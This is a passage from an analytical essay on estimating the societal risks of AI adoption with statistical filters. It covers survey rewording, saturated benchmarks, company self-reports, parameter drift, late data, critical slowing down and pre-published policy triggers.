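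In November 2025, the Census Bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions". Measured adoption rose from about 10 to 17 percent, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), with no matching surge in actual use. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) reports growth of 3.9 percentage points over the year to September 2025. A filter that treated the jump as real growth would therefore register almost two years of adoption at once. Since no sudden loss followed, the filter could then wrongly lower its estimate of the harm from AI adoption.

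It is safer to treat the new question as a separate instrument, with an unknown offset for each industry and a large error on its first readings, than to multiply the old figures by a constant. Among five large industries, Allen finds that the jump ranged from 47 percent in professional services to 159 percent in manufacturing, so no single constant fits them all. A conversion borrowed from European surveys, which ask about both narrow and broad uses, works no better. The St. Louis Fed used one to predict a broad American rate of 34 percent, but the rate measured with the new question was half that.

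Switching between surveys would be worse. At the end of 2025, the Census measure showed 18 percent of firms using AI, while a survey of executives found that 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms that used it. Allen attributes much of the gap to the second figure giving more weight to large employers. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weights Census data by employment and gets only 32 percent, so weighting seems to explain 14 of the 60 points. Most of the rest probably comes from differences in who answers and what they count as using AI.

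A quantity can also grow beyond an instrument's range. METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, said in May 2026 that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. If an analyst enters 16 hours for each new model, the filter will wrongly show that progress has stopped. The right entry is "at least 16 hours", which lets the filter estimate higher values.

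Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February, and it used its own models to make the ratings. If those ratings are biased, further ratings will have the same bias. For figures from AI companies, the analyst should include an unknown bias in the state, so that repeated reports can't push the uncertainty to zero.

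### Overconfidence, drift and late data

If a filter treats g as constant, its uncertainty shrinks with every reading until new readings barely change its estimate. Suppose it starts with an uncertainty of ± 0.10 and receives one reading a year, also accurate to ± 0.10. After ten years its estimate is 0.35 ± 0.03, and the next reading has a gain of only 1/12. If g then jumps to 0.55, the estimate will take more than 30 years to pass 0.5.

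Couplings may well drift as AI changes how people and institutions react, so the filter should allow for it. If the analyst adds a random yearly step to g, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the gain settles at 0.39 and the estimate passes 0.5 about three years after the jump. However, the uncertainty then never falls below about ± 0.06, however long the record is. Ward and colleagues similarly drew new arrival and departure rates each day in their Leeds work, because one busy day is little guide to the next.

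Like drift, errors in the model can cause overconfidence. The usual check is to count how often observations fall within two standard deviations of the forecast. If this happens much less than 95 percent of the time, the analyst should spread the copies further apart, which is called **inflation**, or allow for a larger model discrepancy. However, this check can miss errors in individual parameters. In the toy model, the forecasts were only slightly worse when the filter had to estimate the two rates, even though both estimates were wrong. The analyst should therefore also run the filter on simulated data with known couplings and report only the combinations it recovers.

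Late data cause a more predictable error. The 2026 democracy indices cover years up to 2025, and a filter that treats last year's score as current will underestimate a growing loss. With the earlier push and recovery rate and a true g of 0.6, the loss reaches 24.6 percent in year 10. An analyst who enters the year 9 loss as the year 10 value will estimate g at 0.54. Entering the year 8 loss gives 0.47, which makes a runaway society look stable. The remedy is to apply each reading to the year it describes and then rerun the model up to the present.

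### Slow recovery as a warning

One warning sign requires no estimate of the couplings: the slower recovery near a tipping point, known as **critical slowing down**. In the running model with equal links and a recovery rate of 0.2 a year, an extra loss shared by all three domains fades at the rate r − 2k:

| g | Time for the extra loss to halve | Correlation between successive years |
|---|---|---|
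| 0 | 3.5 years | 0.82 |
| 0.3 | 8.7 years | 0.92 |
| 0.4 | 17 years | 0.96 |
| 0.45 | 35 years | 0.98 |

The last column matters when there is no single large shock to follow. Small disturbances then accumulate, so each year's loss correlates more strongly with the previous year's once the analyst removes the overall trend. But with 30 yearly readings, this correlation has a standard error of about 0.07, too large to distinguish g = 0.3 from g = 0.4.

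False alarms are common for other reasons too. If recessions start to last longer, losses will look more persistent even though society recovers as fast as before. Using an index that averages several years has the same effect. Studying only famous collapses exaggerates how well the warning works, because systems that collapse purely by chance can display the signal beforehand, as the ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed with simulations in 2012.

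The warning may also not appear. In the one-equation model with m = 0.7 and a pressure of 0.06, one crisis that adds ten points to a low, stable loss is enough to push it past the threshold, with no further slowing beforehand. Rapidly rising pressure can also push a society past the threshold before anyone has enough data to see a trend. Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen found no such warning in ice-core records of abrupt climate changes during the last ice age, and concluded in 2010 that random fluctuations had probably triggered the changes.

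Deliberate tests would produce better data than waiting for a crisis. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. A tax office could switch off its AI systems for a week each year and record how long its staff take to reach their normal speed. If that time doubled over a few years, it would be a clear sign that the office had become less able to recover, though not evidence of a threshold for the whole country.

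### Writing the rule before the evidence arrives

Officials who decide afterwards what the evidence means can always find a reason to wait. They can avoid this by publishing a rule in advance. For two policies of equal cost, weakening the links was the better choice in the earlier comparison when the chance of strong couplings was above 8 percent. With that as a rough trigger, a rule might read:

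Each March, the statistics office will publish the chance that g exceeds 0.5, using the listed indicators and a fixed model. If the chance is above 8 percent, limits on lobbying and media ownership will take effect within six months. If it stays below 4 percent for three years, the legislature will vote on whether to keep the limits. Readings from a reworded survey will count only after the old and new questions have run side by side for a year. If the yearly recovery test takes twice as long as it did in the first year, the office will review the model within three months.

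In the first worked example, both studies gave the same estimate of g. The limits take effect after the study with an error of ± 0.20, which leaves the chance at 9 percent, but not after the study with an error of ± 0.10, which brings it down to 2 percent. Companies that oppose the limits would therefore have a reason to pay for more precise data.

The office should also publish how often the rule would go wrong. With the drifting filter and one reading a year with an error of ± 0.10, the rule would trigger in about 1 year in 100 if g is 0.3, and in about 1 in 10 if g is 0.35. If g is 0.55, the rule would fail to trigger in fewer than 1 year in 300 once the filter has settled. These rates assume far better readings than anyone has today. With worse readings, the chance would stay above 8 percent for most of the early years, and the limits would take effect because of ignorance rather than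 evidence. Legislators should decide beforehand whether they accept that.
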